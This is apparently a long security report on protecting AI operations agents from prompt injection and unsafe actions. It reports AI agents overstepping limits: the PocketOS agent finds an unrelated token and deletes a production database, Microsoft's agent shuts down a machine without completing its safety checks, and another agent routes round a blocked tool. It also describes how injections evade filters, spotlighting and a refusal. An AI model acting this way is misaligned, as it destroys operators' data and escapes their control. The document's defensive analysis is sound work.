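| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The range is very wide, so the choice of model matters. But the zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not prove that the model is safe. It never copied the attacker's command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of the attack runs and in none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the planted text influenced it.

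Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address, and issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five runs, but it followed a disguised one, which cited a fake company procedure, in all five.

An instruction to report without making repairs worked well for most models. But the tools remained available, so compliance depended on the model, and Llama did not follow the instruction in almost a third of the runs. The shop can enforce the same restriction by giving the agent a read-only role.

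The last column shows that agents can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking them. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44 percent of the harmless runs. Some of Shah's harmless records described incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the commands they had used. An agent that treats old repair notes as current instructions could cause an outage.

### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows combine GitHub's automation system with an AI agent. A team writes the agent's instructions in plain English, and an event such as a new issue starts it. In July 2026, Levi of Noma Security showed in *GitLost* that an outsider could use one of these workflows to read a private repository. Levi ran the demonstration on test repositories.

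The workflow started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi's team filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the introductory files from a public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment.

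The attacker needed no access to the organisation. Levi describes the attacker as unauthenticated, but GitHub requires an account to file an issue.

GitHub's default protections for these workflows give the agent read-only permissions, restrict its network access, and let it write only through outputs that the workflow's author has listed in advance. Levi also encountered guardrails meant to prevent this kind of disclosure, but after trying several variations, found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing.

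| Layer | What it allowed | Why that wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reading repositories | The permission included private ones |
| Output limits | Posting a comment | Anyone could read the comment |
| Network | Traffic to GitHub | The private data leaked through GitHub itself |
| Model's refusal | Ordinary requests | A reworded request got past it |

The first three are enforced limits, and they worked as configured. The data leaked through a destination the network layer permitted, which is a common problem. The only remaining safeguard was the model's choice of which repositories to discuss in public, and that choice was wrong.

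According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, the product was still a technical preview. Forkast reports that GitHub changed its documentation but published no security advisory and made no public statement. Levi calls the problem a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration.

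Both descriptions are partly right. Someone had to give the workflow access to private repositories, and GitHub can't know whether a particular team needs that access. But a team might reasonably want an agent that answers questions about all its code without realising that strangers can question it too, and a documentation change won't help if the team doesn't read it.

Forkast uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped Levi's attack. The simplest change is to give a workflow that reads public issues access only to public repositories. A team that needs wider access could post the workflow's answers somewhere private instead.

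### The Azure DevOps finding

Two weeks later, Manifold Security published a similar attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking pull request with a hidden comment in its description. A developer reading the description in a browser would not see the comment, but an AI coding agent would receive it through Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps.

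When a developer asked an agent to review a pull request in which an attacker had hidden instructions, the agent followed them using the developer's permissions. It could then collect data from projects that the attacker had no right to see.

On-behalf-of access is one way to address the confused deputy problem, because it stops people from using an agent to exceed their own permissions. It didn't help here because the attacker only wrote the text, and the requests came from the account of the developer who asked for the review. That developer was authorised to open the other projects, so Azure DevOps allowed the requests.

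A narrower token would have helped. To review a change in one project, the agent needs access only to that project and perhaps a few shared libraries. With a token limited to those, the agent could not have accessed anything else, even when following the hidden comment's instructions.

Spotlighting, Microsoft's protection against hidden instructions, marks text so that a model can tell outside data from its user's instructions. But Microsoft's server did not apply it to pull request descriptions, according to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026).

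A month earlier, Microsoft had found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub workflows. The action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but it did not apply the same isolation to the tool that reads files. The agent could therefore open a system file that lists environment variables and find an API key there. Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking access to the sensitive files.

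Each product had a protection that covered one route but missed another. A credential broker would have made the second gap less serious, because the workflow would have had no key to expose.

### Filters and training against injection

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks text for malicious instructions before the agent reads it. The AIOps attack evaded filters from Microsoft and Meta every time, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85 percent of the planted text. None of the three raised a false alarm.

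Shah got similar results with cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's caught none, and AWS's did not inspect the results of tool calls. Every filter Shah tested could detect the same instructions when they appeared alone, but surrounding timestamps, service names and error messages were enough to hide them. Google told Shah that it does not accept filter bypasses under its vulnerability reward programme.

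Spotlighting tries to help the agent's own model recognize untrusted text, instead of screening the text first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of standard attacks succeeded against spotlighting and against a related method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When a search program kept rewriting its attacks according to the results, more than 95 percent succeeded against each method.

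People also beat these defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, they found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated-request method.

One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. The false repair in the AIOps experiments similarly presents the attacker's action as part of the job. Repeating the user's request does little to help, because the attacker's action already appears to serve that request.

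Adding spotlighting to pull request descriptions would therefore be worthwhile, but it would mostly stop attackers who do not adapt.

Another approach is to train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including three of this kind, against new attacks and found none robust. Developers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of the 12, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

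These tests gave the attacker plenty of computing power and feedback on each attempt. An outsider writing to the shop's error log would usually get less feedback, because the agent's diagnosis stays inside the company. But the outsider could first practise on a copy of the same model. In GitLost, the agent answered in public, so anyone could see which wording worked.

Filters, spotlighting and training all depend on a model's judgment. They make an attack harder and can alert a company to a clumsy attempt, but the company should set the agent's permissions assuming these defenses will sometimes fail.

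### Removing outsiders' text from logs

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent sees any text, the system removes the parts that outsiders can control, so no model has to recognise an attack. This is possible because most log entries follow a pattern that the application's developers chose, with only a few variable parts.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a unique marker to every input it can find. It then searches the logs and other records for the marker to find where outsiders' text ends up. For each affected type of record, it creates a template that separates the fixed parts from the user's input. A model helps write the templates, but it receives no text from real users at this stage.

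When the agent later reads a log, ordinary software applies the templates and replaces each piece of user input with a label. If the shop's log contained a malicious delivery note, the agent would see something like "delivery_note#12". The same note always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one input caused several errors. Engineers can read the original text in the raw log.

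None of the earlier attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests whether text planted in security logs can hide an attack from a model analysing them. It also found a large difference between unprotected and sanitised logs in at least one test.

The defence had little effect on task completion. Across 12 operations tasks, each run three times, the agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. But these tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If an unusual character in a delivery note crashed the shop's order page, AIOpsShield would hide the evidence from the agent, and an engineer would have to find it.

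The repeated attacks were also not adapted to the new defence. An attacker who knew about AIOpsShield would look for an input that the setup had missed, or for a record with no regular structure. The shop has an advantage in that search because it can read its own source code. It would need to repeat the setup whenever a release changed what the application logs.

AIOpsShield provides an enforced limit for the records its templates cover, but it can't do so for issues, pull requests or support tickets, because the agent needs to read what people wrote there.

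### Separating reading from acting

Another option is to prevent text the agent has to read from determining its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which does this with two models and an ordinary program between them.

Suppose that an engineer at the shop asks the agent to summarise a support ticket and send the summary to whoever is on call:

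1. The first model reads the engineer's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, gets a summary, looks up the engineer on call and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program one step at a time.
3. A second model reads the ticket and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't carry out any instructions in the ticket.
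4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those labels with the company's policy. It could refuse, for example, to send customer data to an address that came from the ticket.

A malicious ticket can't add a step to the program, but CaMeL does not prevent it from making the summary false. If the ticket recommended a false repair, the on-call engineer might read it in the summary and apply it by hand.

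CaMeL enforces a limit, but its protection depends on the quality of the policy. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and similar office work, it completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

That is a modest drawback for office work, but it would probably be a bigger one when investigating an outage, because the first model has to write its program before anyone has read the evidence. An engineer decides where to look next based on what the logs show, such as a failed database connection or an expired certificate. A program can include branches for some faults, but it can't anticipate every one. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences based on expected behaviour do not transfer easily to open-ended incident work.

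Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) take a broader view in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. Three of the others would suit parts of the shop's work:

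- **Action selector.** The model turns an engineer's request into one action from a fixed list and never reads the result. This is very safe but useless for investigation.
- **Plan then execute.** The agent decides which tools to call before it reads any logs. A malicious log line can't add a command, although it may change the content of a planned one, such as the text of a message. The agent also can't follow an unexpected lead.
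- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call reads each ticket or log entry and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the entry mentions a database error. Another step combines the answers. A malicious entry can falsify its own answer but can't affect how the system reads the others. The agent may miss a pattern that only appears when it reads several entries together.

The paper describes example applications but doesn't measure how many tasks agents complete, so it has no figure to compare with CaMeL's. How much an agent can still do depends on how tightly the company restricts it. These patterns are enforced only if ordinary software applies the restrictions. If the model is merely instructed to stick to its plan, compliance still depends on the model's judgment.

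The shop could combine these ideas by splitting its agent in two. One part would investigate freely with read-only permissions and no way to send data outside the company. It would report its finding on a fixed form, with a cause from a list and the name of the affected resource. The other part would read the form, but never the logs or tickets, and choose from a few repairs, such as restarting the web application.

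An attacker who fooled the first part could cause an unnecessary restart, but could not make the second part install software from an outside site, because the list of repairs would not include that. Adding a missing database index would not be on the list either, so an engineer would have to do it.

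## Limits on actions, approval, logging and recovery

An operations agent limited to a short list of approved repairs can still choose the wrong one. Restarting a web application may end an outage or cause one, depending on the state of the system at that moment. The agent's role permits the restart in either case, because the role assignment doesn't depend on that state.

### A shutdown without its safety checks

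Microsoft's own agent made this kind of mistake. Microsoft had told it to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and return their hardware to Azure) only after completing five safety checks. Once, the logging service went down when the agent had finished three of them. The agent should have stopped and asked a person, but it matched the situation to a past case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down.

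The agent used valid credentials and a permitted route, and no data leaked, so network and identity controls had no violation to detect. An approval step would have let someone refuse the command, but the approval policy didn't cover the path the command took.

The five checks existed only as an instruction, so the model had to distinguish a check it couldn't run from one that had passed. Ordinary software could instead collect the results and refuse the shutdown command unless all five checks had passed recently. A missing result would then block the shutdown, as a failed one would.

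### Reads run, writes wait, deletes fail

Under Microsoft's current rule, the agent runs reads immediately, waits for a person's approval before writes, and can't delete anything. According to Microsoft's guide to repairs, a blocked deletion returns an error with instructions to do it in the Azure portal. The agent also refuses every command for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys. Before it changes a resource, it checks for a management lock, which protects the resource from changes.

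The rule is easy to understand and predict, but it is crude. Microsoft's examples of write commands include restarting a web application, which might cause a minute of downtime, and creating a role assignment, which could give an account lasting power over production. Deallocating a virtual machine also counts as a write, so the block on deletions would not have prevented Microsoft's incident.

Microsoft is building a replacement in which a guard outside the agent's reasoning scores each action before it runs. The score depends on the operation, the target, and whether the evidence is current and comes from more than one source. Low-risk actions with good evidence go ahead, while actions with a critical target or weak evidence stop for review.

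The table below shows how three actions at the shop would probably fare. The last column is an inference from Microsoft's description, because Microsoft has not published its scores or thresholds.

| Proposed action | Evidence | Current rule | Risk scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the web application in staging | It failed a health check a minute ago, and its logs show that it ran out of memory | Waits for approval | Runs |
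| Restart the web application in production | The logs are unavailable, but a restart helped last month | Waits for approval | Stops for review |
| Delete a staging database that looks unused | Nobody has queried it for 30 days | Blocked | Probably stops for review |

The first two rows contain the same command. Under the current rule, an administrator gets two similar requests and has to notice that one is supported by almost no evidence. Scoring would remove the harmless request, so the administrator could give the other more attention. The deletion is harder to classify because the agent may be wrong about what the database is for and may be unable to restore it.

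Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

### What autonomous mode allows

Microsoft says that every change currently needs human approval, but the product's documentation describes two run modes, only one of which requires it. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

The agent's default mode is Review, but that setting applies only to plans and tasks with no mode of their own. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. If the shop writes a response plan for failed health checks without changing the mode, and has given the agent a role that permits restarts, the agent could restart a production service without approval. Without that role, it would have to request on-behalf-of access even in Autonomous mode.

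The two descriptions are consistent if the stricter rule describes how Microsoft runs its own agent, though Microsoft doesn't say so. The product settings are the better guide for customers. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. It also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching the ones people consistently approve to Autonomous.

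In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email, post to Microsoft Teams or query an outside data source without approval. At the shop, the agent would need approval to restart an empty staging server but not to email a customer's address to someone, unless an administrator had added a separate check.

### Tool rules and the other way round

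Those separate checks include tool access policies, with which an administrator can allow or forbid particular tools and commands. Microsoft applies the rules in this order:

1. A "deny" rule blocks the call.
2. An "allow" rule runs the call immediately, even in Review mode.
3. An "ask" rule pauses for approval in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the system approves the call automatically.
4. If no rule matches, the tool's default behaviour applies.

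In Autonomous mode, nobody sees the deployments covered by an "ask" rule, although the administrator who wrote the rule might reasonably expect a person to see each one. Stopping deployments in both modes requires a "deny" rule.

The second step is also a concern. According to Microsoft's page on run modes, only administrators can approve actions. But any user can add an "allow" rule for their own conversation, and "allow" outranks "ask", so as documented, an engineer could skip the administrator's approval. Microsoft may prevent this by also checking the engineer's role, and the shop can find out by trying it from an ordinary account.

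RunAgents, another agent platform, ranks "approval required" above "allow", which is the safer order, and blocks anything that no rule mentions. By contrast, Agenta's *Control what an agent can do* describes a product in which every new agent starts with all its tools allowed.

#### The same effect through another tool

Suppose a team forbids every Azure delete command in the agent's shell. Microsoft's pattern for shell commands also covers the Azure and Kubernetes command tools, but it doesn't cover Python, so the rule would not match a Python script that the agent wrote to delete the same resource. To catch such a script, an administrator has to write a second rule for Python and predict what the script might look like.

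Microsoft found that its own agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that bypassed the checks. Microsoft has closed that gap, but the problem can return whenever someone adds a tool. It can also occur without an attacker, since an agent trying to finish a job may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do it.

Hooks, the customer's own checks on tool calls, have similar weaknesses. In *Agent Hooks*, a Microsoft walkthrough, Suri (2026) has an agent fix a database that has run out of connections. A script permits one repair, restarting the database server, and forbids destructive commands such as dropping a table. Suri writes that only approved operations can run, but the hook runs after the tool has finished, so it could report a deleted table but not prevent the deletion.

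The script also allows any command that appears on neither list. Suri says it would block changes to firewall rules, but nothing in it matches such a change. It checks for permitted commands first and accepts a match anywhere in the text, so a command that restarted the server and then deleted it would pass.

Microsoft's current documentation, *Agent Hooks*, tells customers to put preventive checks in a hook that runs before the tool, and warns that a list of forbidden commands catches only the spellings its author thought of. However, if a hook crashes, the action goes ahead by default, and a hook on the main agent doesn't apply to the sub-agents that agent starts. A hook can also override a "deny" rule, although only administrators can create hooks.

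#### Checking at the resource

A check at the resource applies whichever tool the agent uses. Azure management commands go through Azure Resource Manager, whether they come from a shell, a Python script or the portal. Azure Policy can examine each request and refuse it before it takes effect, according to Lilly Tech Systems, a training site. The decision depends on the operation and the resource, not on who is calling. One rule against deleting production databases would therefore stop both the shell command and the script.

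Azure Policy doesn't cover what happens inside a database. A command to delete every order goes straight to the database server, so the shop has to block it with the database's own permissions.

If the agent edits deployment code instead of sending commands, the pipeline can check the change before applying it. Many deployment tools can list what they will create, alter or remove. The pipeline could use this list to block any change that would remove a database or open one to the internet, even if a reviewer had approved the code.

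### What approvers see

Microsoft's guide to repairs includes a sample approval request that arrives at 3:47 a.m. A web application is using 94 percent of its memory, and the agent recommends a restart because memory use has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has released new code recently, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. The request shows two buttons below this evidence.

The request is clear, and the restart is probably right. But the third piece of evidence is the kind that misled the agent in the virtual machine incident, and a request to deallocate that machine could have looked just as reasonable. The approver also needed to know that the agent had tried and failed to run two of the five checks, but the request leaves this out. The exact command and a way to undo it would also help.

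Even a good approval request is useless if nobody reads it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that people review a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

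Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, and an administrator of a real order database would probably take more care. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was about to make automated approval the default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. Microsoft says its agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident, so asking a person to approve each one would create the conditions in which the testers did worst.

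A team could ask people to approve whole plans instead of individual actions, since plans seem to get more scrutiny. Microsoft objects that everything after the approval then runs unchecked. Ordinary software could address this by restricting the agent to the commands and resources in the approved plan and requiring new approval for any departure from it.

### A model as the approver

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them and decides whether to block them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach.

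The error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, March: 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
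| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17 percent figure is based on few cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in the cases the classifier missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It sometimes accepted a remark like "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

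The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test whose tasks, such as restarting services, cancelling jobs and deleting old files, resemble operations work more closely than Anthropic's do. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which resource it covered or how much damage a mistake would do. The miss rate is high partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier. But even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the risky ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

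A model labelled the actions as safe or risky and people checked the labels, but other reviewers might draw the line elsewhere. The test also predates improvements that Anthropic reported in August, when it said it had given the classifier more context and cut its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Still, someone dealing with an outage is likely to type a vague request such as "restart the order service" when there are two order services.

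Microsoft names Anthropic's auto mode as a precedent for its own risk scoring, but the two designs use different inputs. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and a malicious log line can't reach it directly. However, the classifier also can't check the evidence behind a command. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

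Microsoft's guard has to evaluate evidence, and in operations much of that evidence is text that outsiders can write. If the guard used the same poisoned log as the agent, it might reach the same false conclusion. The guard would be safer if it repeated the important measurements itself, for example by checking through Azure whether the machine still responds.

Anthropic's results are good evidence for using automated approval instead of relying on people who are tired of clicking through prompts. However, the results don't justify relying on a classifier alone in production, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

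### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
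2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
3. It needed a token for that, so it searched for one. It found one in an unrelated file, which Crane had created for managing web domains.
4. It sent a single delete request to Railway's API, which asked for no confirmation. The volume belonged to production.

The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

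When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one. However, the rule it quoted about destructive commands referred only to Git commands, so an agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the volume.

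#### Which credential?

News reports disagree about how the agent got access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". The Freedom of the Press Foundation similarly says the developer gave the model access to production. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a misused root token.

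In Crane's account and Railway's, which are more reliable here, the agent found the token on its own. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the token was on the user's machine and covered the whole account. "Root token" is therefore a fair description, but nobody had given the token to the agent for this task. Reducing the agent's assigned permissions would have changed nothing, whereas a sandbox without stored credentials would have left it with no token to find.

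Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment in a project, so Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively root is too strong. A token for staging would not have worked on a production volume, though Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's claim is better supported when applied to the operations a token allows, because Railway describes these tokens by where they work and offers none that can only manage domains.

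#### A safeguard on one route only

Railway already kept volumes deleted in its dashboard for 48 hours to protect against accidental deletion. The agent's deletion went through the API, which skipped that delay. The dashboard can also collect changes and show them for review before applying them, but the agent's request bypassed that step too.

Another Railway customer encountered the gap before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asks to recover data lost on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API, announcing the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

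### The AWS disruption and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times later blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make live changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. The story relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

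Amazon replied that "misconfigured access controls", not AI, caused the event, and that any developer tool or manual action could have produced the same result. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do.

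In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts are compatible. The deletion was possible because the role was too broad, but a person with the same role might well have looked for a smaller repair than deleting a live environment. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which addresses both problems because a second person has to agree before anyone, with or without an agent, can make such a change.

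### What logs have to record

The public dispute over Kiro is partly about who or what made a decision, and a good log would let the company settle that internally. Microsoft suggests that for every important action, a platform should be able to identify who asked for it, what the agent did and touched, what data the action carried, what evidence supported it, and whose authority the agent used. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar record, called decision–action lineage, that runs from the source data through the decision to its effect.

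Suppose an engineer at the shop asks the agent to fix failing orders. The agent proposes a restart, a manager approves it, and the agent carries it out with its managed identity. Azure SRE Agent's logs, as Microsoft documents them, spread this across several records:

| Question | Answer in the example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The engineer | The conversation, found through its thread ID |
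| Who approved? | The manager | The approval event |
| Whose authority? | The agent's managed identity | The record of the repair |
| What changed? | The web application restarted | The event for the Azure command |
| On what evidence? | A failed health check and a log search | The inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls |

A trace ID connects the events that belong to one request. The documented fields for a tool call identify the agent and the conversation but not the person, so the shop should try reconstructing an action before an emergency. It should search all tool calls, not just Azure commands, because a change made by a Python script may appear in the log only as a script run.

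Logs need to include failed checks too. If the log of the virtual machine incident had listed only the three successful checks, an investigator might have concluded that the agent had been careful.

Actions are harder to trace across clouds. When Azure SRE Agent works in AWS, the AWS log shows a session name that identifies the agent, but Microsoft uses the same name for every investigation. A team would have to match the times in the Azure and AWS logs to find out which incident led to a particular AWS request.

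These logs include tool output, which may contain customer data or passwords, so access to them should be limited. The agent's monitoring role lets it change monitoring settings across the subscription, so the shop should send a copy of the logs to a place where the agent's identity can't alter or delete them.

### Stopping the agent

Anthropic's auto mode automatically hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the program ends. This stops an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not one whose first harmful action is allowed.

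Only an administrator can stop or delete Azure SRE Agent, according to Microsoft's table of roles. An on-call engineer who is an ordinary user can see the agent causing damage but can't stop it, so at least one person on call needs the administrator role.

Switching the agent off is only part of the job, because its credentials may outlive it. The shop would take these steps:

1. Stop the agent, so that it doesn't begin any new work.
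2. Remove the role assignments from its managed identity instead of waiting for its tokens to expire.
3. Revoke its access to GitHub, the ticket system and AWS separately, since removing an Azure role has no effect on them.
4. End the sessions of any administrator who had lent the agent permissions.
5. Check for commands that Azure has already accepted, which may still finish.

The shop can practise stopping an agent in staging and time it. Even a well-rehearsed team will take minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so recovery matters more than stopping the agent when a single request can do the damage.

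### Backups the agent can't reach

PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its data also cut off access to them. Crane says Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site. Either way, Crane could not restore a recent copy without Railway's help, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

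The shop should use a separate identity only for backups. That identity needs permission to write new copies, but not to delete old ones before a set date. The operations agent should have no role on the backups. If the backups are in a separate subscription, a role assigned over the whole production subscription won't include them by accident.

On-behalf-of access could still undo this arrangement if the administrator who approves the agent's repairs also manages the backups. The agent may then be able to use that person's permissions to reach the backups as well as the systems it repairs. The shop can avoid this by giving backup administrators a second account for managing backups, which they never use to approve the agent's work.

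A delay before permanent deletion is also worthwhile, but 48 hours is short. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but a company that discovered such a loss on Monday morning would have been too late to reverse it.

The shop also has to test its backups by restoring one into an empty environment and checking that recent orders are there. The test shows how long recovery takes and how many orders the shop would lose. Those results help the shop decide which changes the agent may make without approval.

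## How the layers work together, threat by threat

An attack on the shop's operations agent now has to get past several controls. The shop has set them up as follows:

| Layer | The shop's settings |
|---|---|
| Private networking | The order database accepts only private connections. The agent's outbound traffic passes through a firewall that permits a short list of hostnames, including GitHub, and the shop restricts name lookups too. |
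| Narrow roles | The agent's managed identity can read settings and logs and can restart the web application. It has no login for the order database and no role on the backups. |
| Sandbox and credential broker | The agent's commands run on a separate machine that holds no credentials. |
| Action limits | Changes wait for an administrator and deletions fail. Azure Policy refuses any change that would open the order database to the internet. |

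### One poisoned log line

An attacker places an order with a long delivery note that makes the order form fail, and the application copies the note into its error log. The note reads like part of a repair guide, with steps for collecting evidence and fixing a database fault. An alarm starts the agent, which finds the note while looking for a cause. Suppose the model believes all of it and tries every step:

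1. The agent tries to download a diagnostic program from the attacker's website. The site isn't on the firewall's list, so the download fails.
2. It tries to read recent orders. The private endpoint carries the connection, because the agent is on the shop's network, but the database refuses the login.
3. It searches its machine for an access token to include in a report. The sandbox has none, and a handle from the broker would be useless to the attacker.
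4. It tries to reopen the order database to the internet. Azure refuses because the agent's identity can't change the database, so the agent asks an administrator to lend their permissions. Even if the administrator agrees, Azure Policy refuses the change.
5. It proposes restarting the web application. Its identity permits this, so the only remaining check is the administrator who has to approve it. A careless approval would cost the shop perhaps a minute of downtime.
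6. It uploads part of the log to a GitHub repository named in the note, using a login token that the attacker included. This works, because the firewall permits GitHub by hostname and the request needs nothing from the broker.
7. It closes the alarm. This probably works too, because both of Microsoft's permission levels let the agent close alarms across the subscription.

The GitHub upload could expose other customers' delivery notes. The shop could decrypt and inspect its GitHub traffic, but it would be cheaper to stop logging the notes, which would remove the attacker's way in and much of the data they could steal. To make up for the closed alarm, the shop can have alarms notify an engineer directly as well as start the agent.

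The false diagnosis may also outlast the investigation. According to Microsoft, the agent permanently stores lessons from its sessions, and these could include the attacker's explanation. Anyone cleaning up after the attack should check these lessons as well as the log.

### Removing one layer at a time

Without private networking, the download succeeds and the attacker's program runs in the sandbox. The program can fetch new commands and send back whatever the agent has read, so the attacker is no longer limited to a fixed note. It still finds no credentials, and the order database still refuses its login. However, the database also has a public address again, so anyone on the internet can try to log in.

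Broad roles do more damage to customers' privacy. If the shop had given the agent a login that can read the order table, the agent could read every order and send the data out through GitHub without breaking a network rule, much as private code left through a permitted destination in GitLost. Approval would not help, because the agent can read without it. In its June 2026 documentation, Microsoft called role assignments the primary security boundary and network integration a complementary one, which looks right for the shop's customer data.

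If the shop removed the credential broker and kept tokens in the sandbox, the agent could upload an Azure token to the attacker's repository. The attacker could then send commands to Azure from their own computer, without going through the agent or its review mode. Narrow roles would still limit the attacker to reading settings and logs and restarting the web application, and Azure Policy would still protect the database's network setting. A stolen GitHub token might be worse, since the attacker could use it to change deployment code. PocketOS lacked both protections, and its agent found a stored token that worked across the whole account.

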